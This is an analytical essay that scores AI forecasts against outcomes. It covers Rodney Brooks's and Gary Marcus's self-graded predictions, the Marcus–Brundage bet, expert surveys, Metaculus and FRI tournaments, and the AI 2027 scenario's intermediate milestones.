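In August, Brooks (2026) scored seven more predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, all with dates from 2026 to 2028. By his count, 19 are left, five of them NIML ("not in my lifetime").

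### What a no-earlier-than date can prove

Six of the seven predictions that Brooks marked early said that something would happen no earlier than a given date, and he is almost certainly right that all six will hold. For instance, no robot will be helping old people to wash and use the toilet by the end of 2027, since nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of those tasks. The seventh said that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. It is a miss, because Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024 and Blue Origin paused its flights for two years in January. Brooks later admits this, although he introduces his two spaceflight entries by saying that events have guaranteed both.

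Anyone can often be right by predicting that difficult things won't happen soon, and the later the event comes, the safer the prediction. Brooks's electric-car prediction counts as a success even though he now calls it "probably wildly optimistic". If he had given 2027 as his best guess rather than as the earliest date, he would have had to mark it as a bad miss.

His record looks more ordinary where he committed himself to something happening. Leaving out three predictions about what academics and the press would be saying, six of these have been settled:

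| Prediction | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A private company flies people on a suborbital flight | By 2018 | Met in December 2018 |
| People reach orbit on an American rocket | By 2021 | Met in May 2020 |
| A second company does the same | By 2022 | Missed; Boeing did it in June 2024 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | By 2027 | Met in 2023, in his view |
| People use a conversational agent with long-term context | 2025 | Missed, in his view |
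| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Missed |

He got three right and three wrong, and in all three misses he expected the event too soon.

A no-earlier-than date is worth much more when others are confidently predicting an earlier one. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025 and, by his reading, none had come true. When a forecast fails, an executive who was 80% sure of it gets a Brier score of 0.64, while someone who gave it a 5% chance gets 0.0025 (lower is better). The eighteen were all about one technology, so they are much weaker evidence than eighteen unrelated successes would be. Still, Brooks publicly and correctly disagreed with people who were spending billions on the opposite view.

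### Driverless taxis, strictly and loosely

His taxi predictions are the hardest to score. He predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, served five cities in 2025 and promised five more in 2026. Brooks expected it to keep that promise, but not to grow from ten cities to fifty in 2027. If Waymo doubled its number of cities every year, it would pass fifty in 2029, so his date was not absurdly cautious. In marking this prediction, he counted services in which remote staff can help the cars, although in 2018 he had meant cars that needed no such help. He wrote that this made the target easier to reach, but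 that it still would not be met.

Brooks did not make the other prediction easier. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this, 8 years earlier than I predicted". An eight-year error would be the worst on the scorecard, but he left the entry open because humans were still involved. He calls this "hemming and hawing", a category he added for achievements that resemble what people expected but rely on hidden human help.

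Waymo does use human help. Remote staff direct cars when the software can't determine where to go, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sent so many confirmation requests that staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked the streets. Brooks took about two dozen rides that year. He complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door. This is a better objection than the human help, because his prediction specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points.

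Brooks scores the two predictions inconsistently. He counts remotely assisted cars for the fifty-city prediction, which he gets right either way, but not for the one-city prediction. If he counted them there too, that prediction would probably be wrong.

An optimist would be unlikely to get the same latitude. When Kurzweil marked late predictions "essentially correct", his critics rightly objected. Brooks is no more lenient with the car executives, and says that none of their forecasts that had come due has come true even now. If an executive had promised driverless taxis by 2024 and pointed to Waymo, Brooks would presumably bring up the remote staff. The strict meaning of "driverless" therefore protects his forecast and counts against theirs. He is open about all of this, so anyone can reverse the entry, and an outside judge probably should.

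### The language models he half expected

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and said somebody had already published papers on it. He counts large language models, which took over the field in 2023, as that next big thing. The paper behind them, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. He says he was lucky on the date and had "no idea" it would be language models. At the start of 2023, with ChatGPT already out, he still thought it might be neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

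Brooks's wording is a problem because language models are deep learning. He himself explains that they consist of the same kind of network with many more layers. A grader as strict as he is about Waymo would say that nothing beyond deep learning has arrived yet, and would leave the prediction open until the end of 2027. But he did foresee that the field would unite behind something new, and roughly when, which most people did not.

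His strict grading sometimes lowers his own score too. He marked the conversational agent a miss because language models retain nothing beyond the text they are given. But in April 2025, the year he had named, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. A lenient grader could count that as long-term context.

Brooks has added five predictions for the decade to 2036 that will be harder to score. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He has built and sold humanoid robots, so his opinion carries weight, but "pathetic" is no easier to score than Brockman's "strides".

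### Marcus marks himself

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of generative AI, publishes predictions every year and reviews them himself. For 2025 he made 25, sorted by confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence ones as correct. If "high confidence" means 90%, he should have expected about fifteen to be correct, so his calibration looks good, and his average Brier score for these predictions would be 0.06.

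That score overstates Marcus's skill as a forecaster for the same reason that no-earlier-than dates overstate Brooks's. His *25 AI Predictions for 2025* consists almost entirely of things that would continue or would not happen within twelve months. He predicted that copyright lawsuits would go on, that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) would persist, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Someone who predicted that 2025 would be much like 2024 would have scored nearly as well. Marcus deserves little credit for predicting more lawsuits, just as Kurzweil deserved little for predicting that poverty would still exist.

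Some of Marcus's predictions were bolder because prominent people had said the opposite. He predicted that 2025 would not bring AGI, contrary to Musk's forecast, and that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI. He also expected companies to hype AI agents that would prove unreliable "except possibly in very narrow use cases". Newport largely supports him, giving an example in which ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to pick an item from a drop-down menu. Programming was the exception, and it is hard to call it very narrow, since Claude was already writing about half of Anthropic's merged code that October.

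His financial forecasts have been less accurate. He doubted that OpenAI would get another large funding round, and when it raised one at a valuation above $150 billion, he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He then suggested that 2025 "could well be" the year in which the valuations of big AI companies started to fall, but they rose. He now predicts that people will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but he adds that valuations "may go up before they fall", so no valuation in 2026 could prove him wrong.

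Marcus has also tried to get optimists to bet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (June 2022), Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk's expectation of AGI by 2029. When Musk said in 2024 that AI would outsmart any single person by the end of 2025, Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor had raised the stake on offer to $10 million. Musk took neither bet, and he would have lost the second.

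The 2022 challenge might have gone against Marcus, who had proposed a handful of tests that AI would have to pass. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two of them before 2030. Forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of answering questions about a novel and a 90% chance of converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

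### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

One optimist, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, sets out the terms. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks if he loses. At those odds, the bet is worth taking only for someone at least 91% sure of winning.

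A panel of judges will decide the result, which may take months. They will consider what is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work for each task. Ten separate programs would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. There will be no official result before 2028, so the right-hand column below is an estimate.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
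|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Undecided |
| Answer searching questions about a new novel | Probably met |
| Write biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Undecided |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Doubtful |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Undecided |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Close |
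| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Disputed |
| Convert published proofs into a checkable form | Probably met |

According to *2025 in AI predictions*, AI could perhaps do the reading task at the end of 2025, but it could not do four of the ten tasks. This confirmed another of Marcus's forecasts for that year.

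Mathematics has moved fastest since then. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade, along with versions in Lean, a language for checking proofs. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that each cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Marcus and Brundage's test requires AI to formalise proofs from twenty papers in different fields without a failure, using only results that formal libraries already contain. That is harder than formalising one's own proofs, as OpenAI did, but the gap no longer looks large.

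The best evidence on code comes from MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks from METR and the research group Epoch AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251, and that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks to do it. No model could do the hardest tasks. Writing long programs that are *reliably* free of bugs is a higher standard than finishing one of these tasks.

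The video-game task looks harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it. That result is only indirect evidence about video games, however, and it predates GPT-6 Astra.

Models can't write acceptable legal briefs or obituaries if they make things up. Brooks mentions lawyers and even judges whose AI-drafted documents cited precedents that don't exist. They used ordinary chatbots carelessly, but the wager would presumably allow a system that looks up every case before citing it.

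Seven of the ten tasks do not mention a prize, and even if AI passes all seven, Brundage still needs one of the other three. The books and screenplays look out of reach for now because AI prose is still weak. His best chance is the Nobel-calibre discovery, but the judges will have difficult decisions to make about the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof holds, it is certainly of the highest calibre, but a mathematician worked on it with Claude, and the task requires "little or no human involvement". There is also no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

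Forecasters on Metaculus favoured Marcus from the start, giving him an 83% chance in January 2025. That October, Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* put his chance at 85.5%. Both figures predate the mathematical results of 2026. He is probably still the favourite, but mainly because Brundage needs eight tasks to win. If the threshold were five, Brundage would have a good chance.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded to the new results in early 2026 in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accepted that language models had produced some correct solutions to open mathematical problems, but denied that success on particular tasks is enough to show general intelligence. That position is reasonable, but taken alone it would be impossible to refute. The wager is useful because Marcus agreed in it that completing eight of its ten tasks would be strong evidence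 of generality.

### LeCun's object on the table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made a claim that was much easier to test. In January 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to have written down, so even a "GPT-5000" would not know it.

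The claim failed within about a year, when ChatGPT could answer the question correctly. Later models may have read discussions of LeCun's example, so its exact wording is now a poor test, but they also handle other objects and surfaces. LeCun argued that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He underestimated how much of that knowledge a model can infer from text that never states it directly. His broader view, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, has no date and remains open.

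A single success refutes a forecast that AI will never do something. Vaguer doubts are harder to score. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of having found further progress implausible at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019. This is an opponent's summary of Pinker's attitude over several years. It may be fair, but it can't be scored without dated predictions.

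### Robots and reasoning

On this evidence, sceptics have done well on robots and on how fast people adopt new technology, and badly on reasoning, mathematics and code, where many expert panels were also too cautious. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* covers an older bet that shows the same split. Two forecasters who expected slow progress listed milestones that would count against them. Some were tests of mathematics and programming, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others were a robot that could wash and put away dishes at nearly human speed, and Teslas that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

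*Hurtling through 2026* reports that AI models reached gold-medal standard in 2025 but failed the hardest problem. Several got full marks the following year. Nobody has shown a robot that can do the dishes unsupervised in an ordinary home, and at the end of 2025 Tesla's taxis in Austin still had a human monitor on board when carrying paying customers.

Waymo's robotaxis were in wide use in San Francisco years before Brooks expected anything like them. He was also astonished by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years, or 38% growth a year. Marcus correctly predicted that models would still be unreliable in 2025 even as they improved.

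Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy move at very different speeds, but people expect all four to move as fast as the fastest. That explains his success in forecasting electric cars. It doesn't explain why machines managed proofs so much sooner than dishwashing, since both are questions of capability. A more likely reason is that a computer can check a proof or run a program at once, so a model can practise millions of times and learn from each result, whereas a robot learning to lift old people can't make repeated mistakes without risking injury to them.

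At the start of 2025, Marcus similarly suggested that new models might become very good at tasks for which developers could generate high-quality training data, and improve only slightly elsewhere. He labelled this prediction "low confidence", but it has been more informative about the following two years than most of the seventeen he was sure of. If it is right, AI should manage the books and screenplays last of the ten tasks, well after the proofs and the code.

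## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and platforms over successive years

Brooks and Marcus chose their own questions, so their scores depend partly on what they decided to predict. Surveys and tournaments avoid this problem by asking hundreds of people the same questions. Some organisers have also repeated a question over several years, which shows how the group's views changed.

The longest such series on human-level AI comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Each survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in which machines beat human workers at every task. The wording has hardly changed, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts also asked respondents for probabilities, which Donald Michie apparently did not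 do in his 1972 survey. The table takes its respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and its dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Answers collected | Respondents | Where they had published | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Two machine learning conferences | 2061 | 45 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | The same two | 2059 | 37 |
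| October 2023 | 2,778 | Six venues | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Six venues | 2042 | 18 |

The date moved 19 years earlier in about eight years, a slippage of roughly −2.4. Most of that came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared in between, but AI Impacts also widened its pool from two venues to six, so part of the jump may come from asking different people. (Sarma and colleagues put the jump at 13 years rather than 12, which implies a starting date of 2060.)

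For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers and got 2,052 replies (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The results came out in September 2026, but people had answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 was released. Their forecast of 2042 therefore predates the models of the past two years.

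None of the HLMI dates has arrived, but some of the survey's smaller milestones can already be checked. In 2023, respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model without help. Judging by what coding agents now do at Anthropic and OpenAI, both were probably feasible by 2026. That is early, but not a bad miss for a forecast that gave only even odds.

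### Fifty-six years between two questions

AI Impacts asked other respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each of them better and more cheaply than human workers. This question should have had much the same answer as the one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 50% date for "full automation of labor" was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, when it was 56 years later than the date for HLMI.

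A forecast that full automation will come half a century after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is very hard to defend. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. If so, full automation can't come later than HLMI.

AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but that explanation would make sense if the question had been about jobs that machines had actually taken over.

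Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in the definitions and questions may contribute. Respondents asked about full automation first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, which probably brought more obstacles to mind than being asked about "every task" in the abstract. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without serious disruption, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 56 years.

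AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is by certain years, and asks others in which year its probability will reach certain levels. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing differences like this can also shift the predicted date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" shifts the answer about three times as far as eight years of progress in AI did, so neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much weight as a date. Both dates have become earlier, and that direction is more trustworthy because AI Impacts repeated the same wording each time, so any bias from it should be similar in every round. The size of the change is still unclear, since between 2022 and 2023 one date moved by about 12 years and the other by 48.

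### The date that moved later on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus can change their answers whenever they like, which gives a more continuous record than a survey. One of its best-known questions asks when the first "weakly general" AI will exist. To count, a single system has to do four things:

1. Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would once have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
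2. Score at least 90% on a test of common sense in which the system must work out what ambiguous words refer to.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

Sarma and colleagues describe Metaculus forecasts for AGI shrinking over the years from about fifty years away to about five. More recently, the median date for weakly general AI has moved later. It was 19 April 2027 on 31 August 2025, and 23 August 2028 at the most recent reading, on 26 July 2026. The date moved back 492 days in 329 days, or about 1.5 days for each day that passed, and the expected wait grew from under 20 months to 25.

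The criteria are a better explanation than a general loss of confidence in AI, since the technology improved quickly during those eleven months. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and any model trained on most of the internet has seen far more than ten SAT papers. A company would have to build or adapt a system specially to meet conditions written in 2020, and doing so would not be profitable. The forecasters may therefore be predicting partly when someone will choose to make such a system.

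These four tests probably require less ability than AGI would. But the limit on exam papers has little to do with how general a system is, and it could keep the question open long after most people consider it answered.

### Why good revisions are hard to predict

Forecasters should not be able to predict their own next revision. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and a new model is due to take an important test next month. If the model does well, she will move to 50%, and if it does badly, she will move to 20%. Her 30% makes sense only if she thinks the model has a one in three chance of doing well, because a third of 50% plus two-thirds of 20% is 30%. If she thinks it has an 80% chance of doing well, her forecast should already be 44%.

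In general, if *q* is the chance of good news, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities she would hold after good and bad news, her probability today should be

*p* = *q* · *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *p*₂

The average of her possible revisions is then zero. Her next revision can still be more likely to go one way than the other, as long as the less likely revision is larger. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening this year will lower that number slightly in most months, but raise it to 100% if the breakthrough happens. Counting how many revisions go each way is therefore only a rough test of bias. It is even rougher for median dates, which drift later whenever nothing happens.

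Subject to that caution, the AI Impacts series is weak evidence that AI researchers update too slowly. All three revisions made the HLMI date earlier, against the usual drift, but if each had been equally likely to go either way, all three would still have gone in the same direction a quarter of the time.

The Metaculus series shows the risk of acting on such a pattern. Anyone who in August 2025 expected the dates to keep getting earlier would have been wrong about the next eleven months. Dates can also reverse direction again. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, thought it likely to arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

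### What 169 forecasters expected in 2022

Testing a group's accuracy requires questions whose answers will be known within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, asked such questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or climate change. The other 80 were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, mostly on other subjects.

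Participants competed in teams for money over four stages, and the organisers rewarded them both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers hoped that experts would contribute knowledge and superforecasters judgement, and that the two groups would converge. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the groups did not converge in most categories of risk.

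Thirty-eight of the 172 questions had resolved by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
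| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Both groups missed the Olympiad result by the most. Still, the four results are far from independent, because much the same advances in language models produced all of them.

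Participants in the same tournament expected much faster progress in climate technology than there was, which is good evidence that forecasters do not underestimate technological progress in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, and experts had expected 0.60 million, about 60 times the actual amount.

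The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, so their better results on AI may owe as much to optimism as to knowledge. Over all 38 questions, experts in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

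Neither did better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend, though. These two methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. Extending the trend may therefore predict next year's benchmark scores about as well as a tournament does.

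### The panel that FRI asks again and again

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced FRI's standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. Some of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with results. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, the panel forecast a score of 14% for 2026, but AI systems have reached 33%.

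Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question concerned the 80% time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, that result already exceeded the public's forecast and was within 20 minutes of the experts'.

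The experts' longer forecast is stranger because it implies a sudden slowdown. They expected the horizon to more than double in eight months, from 1.5 hours to 3.4, but gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. They therefore expected growth by about the same factor again to take at least three more years. There could be a good reason to expect this slowdown, but the trend shows no sign of it. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

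FRI asked its panel for the chance that more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median date of 2047.

The assumption changes what 2050 means. An 80% chance that it ever happens this century, multiplied by a 50% chance that it then happens by 2050, is only 40%. The experts put three-quarters of their conditional probability before 2065, so the year in which their overall chance reaches 50% is roughly 2057. (This is approximate, since the median answers to different questions may come from different people.)

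FRI's definition is also demanding. The system must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. "AGI in 2050" and a Metaculus date of 2028 are therefore mostly forecasts of two different events.

The panel tracks changes of opinion better than the AI Impacts surveys do, because many of the same people answer each time. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.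 While 15% of people raised their answer by more than a point, 11% lowered it by that much. Experts now see a 35% chance that AI's effect will be at least as large as agriculture's.

### Does the error carry over to AGI and the economy?

Several kinds of forecasters have recently expected AI to reach benchmark results later than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion from 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts less. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests reading a six-month forecast from them as six to eighteen months. Amodei's 90% forecast, which took eighteen months to come true inside Anthropic, falls at the top of that range.

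Todd has a stake in the answer, because in 2025 he wrote *The case for AGI by 2030* and readers accused him of believing company hype. But he reports that his forecasts for the end of 2026 were too low.

There is a fairly good argument for applying the same correction to AGI forecasts. If someone expected AGI in 2050 partly because she thought Olympiad mathematics would take AI another ten years, the gold-medal result in 2025 removes one of her reasons. She should move her date earlier unless she now thinks the Olympiad was a poor sign of general ability. She may be right about that, but she should be able to say which other result would persuade her.

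The main difficulty is that the two kinds of forecast depend on different tasks. Benchmarks consist mostly of easily checked problems, on which AI has improved fastest. AGI as FRI defines it requires success in every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on whichever occupation takes longest. AI could master mathematics ten years earlier than forecast without changing the AGI date, if matching an experienced manager's judgement still took as long as expected.

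The economic effects of AGI are even less certain. The climate questions suggest that forecasters overestimate progress when it depends on building things and persuading people to pay for them. AI needs data centres and customers, but it also spreads as software, so forecasting its effects is partly like forecasting benchmark scores and partly like forecasting hydrogen production. Altman's remark that OpenAI had been right about the technology and wrong about its economic effects is consistent with this. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract the number of years by which experts missed the Olympiad from their forecasts for jobs or growth.

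The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and the risks they expected by 2100. The accurate forecasters disagreed with one another about the distant future as much as everyone else did, so we can't simply adopt the long-term views of those who were most accurate in 2022.

Some economic forecasts can be checked at the end of the decade. Experts on FRI's panel expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%, according to Portfolio. The tournament has questions on how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of American output comes from software and information services.

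It also has a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both very poor. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01, and the result will provide almost no evidence about which group understood AI better.

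## The AI 2027 scenario, graded against measured progress

On 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts intermediate steps as well as an outcome. Graders can therefore check it along the way, whereas they would have to wait until 2030 to check a simple forecast of AGI by that year. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI agents that get steadily better at AI research. Early in 2027 the agents take over all its programming, and over the rest of that year they bring about *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at practically every intellectual task.

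The table compares some of the intermediate predictions with what happened. The results for 2025 come from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the results for China come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Due | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 74.5% |
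| Mid-2025 | Agents can order food and total a budget, but few people use them | Correct, in the authors' view |
| June 2025 | AI companies worth $500 billion | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Late 2025 | Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| End of 2025 | Leading company's annualized revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Mid-2026 | China's government merges the country's AI projects | No sign of it |
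| Mid-2026 | Best Chinese models about 6 months behind | About 7 months |
| 2026 | Annualized revenue of $55 billion | Passed by July |
| End of 2026 | AI completes three-week software tasks 80% of the time | About 3 hours in May |
| 2027 | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | Open |

Each added detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. Lifland acknowledged this trade-off on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) and argued that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. A few misses are therefore unsurprising, and they matter less than whether events are following the predicted course and how fast.

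### Turning a metric into a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate a *pace* for each measure, which is the actual progress divided by the progress they had predicted. A pace of 1 is exactly on schedule, and 0.5 is half as fast as predicted.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 72% at the time of the prediction, so this required a gain of 13 percentage points. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, so progress was 0.19 times as fast as predicted (2.5/13).

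Other forecasters also overestimated benchmark progress. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 predicted a benchmark score of 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. However, they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting on benchmarks shouldn't make forecasters as a whole change their views much.

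Part of the miss may be due to the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%, just under the 85% that Kokotajlo and Lifland had predicted.

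The other measures gave very different results. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion six months after *AI 2027* came out, rather than the predicted two, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first and got between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do.

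The choice matters because the authors also use the pace to predict dates. In their scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At a different pace, the date is

2025.25 + 1.75/*pace*

A pace of 65% gives a date of December 2027, 58% gives April 2028, and 84% gives about May 2027, so the choice of average moves the date by eleven months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. With that adjustment, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

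In July 2026 Lifland and colleagues said the pace was more like 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in method. In August they dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench score, which had done very badly. They also dropped compute predictions for late 2025, many of which had been on pace. It is reasonable to retire predictions whose dates have passed, but the August figure is not directly comparable with the February one.

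The worst grade in February was for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. The authors put its progress at 17% of the predicted pace. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.3 to 1.5, and later learned that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. Uplift would have grown by the predicted amount, but measured from the original starting point it would not have grown at all. Their research group, the AI Futures Project, told a reader that it had published the scenario before METR's trial of early-2025 tools, in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI.

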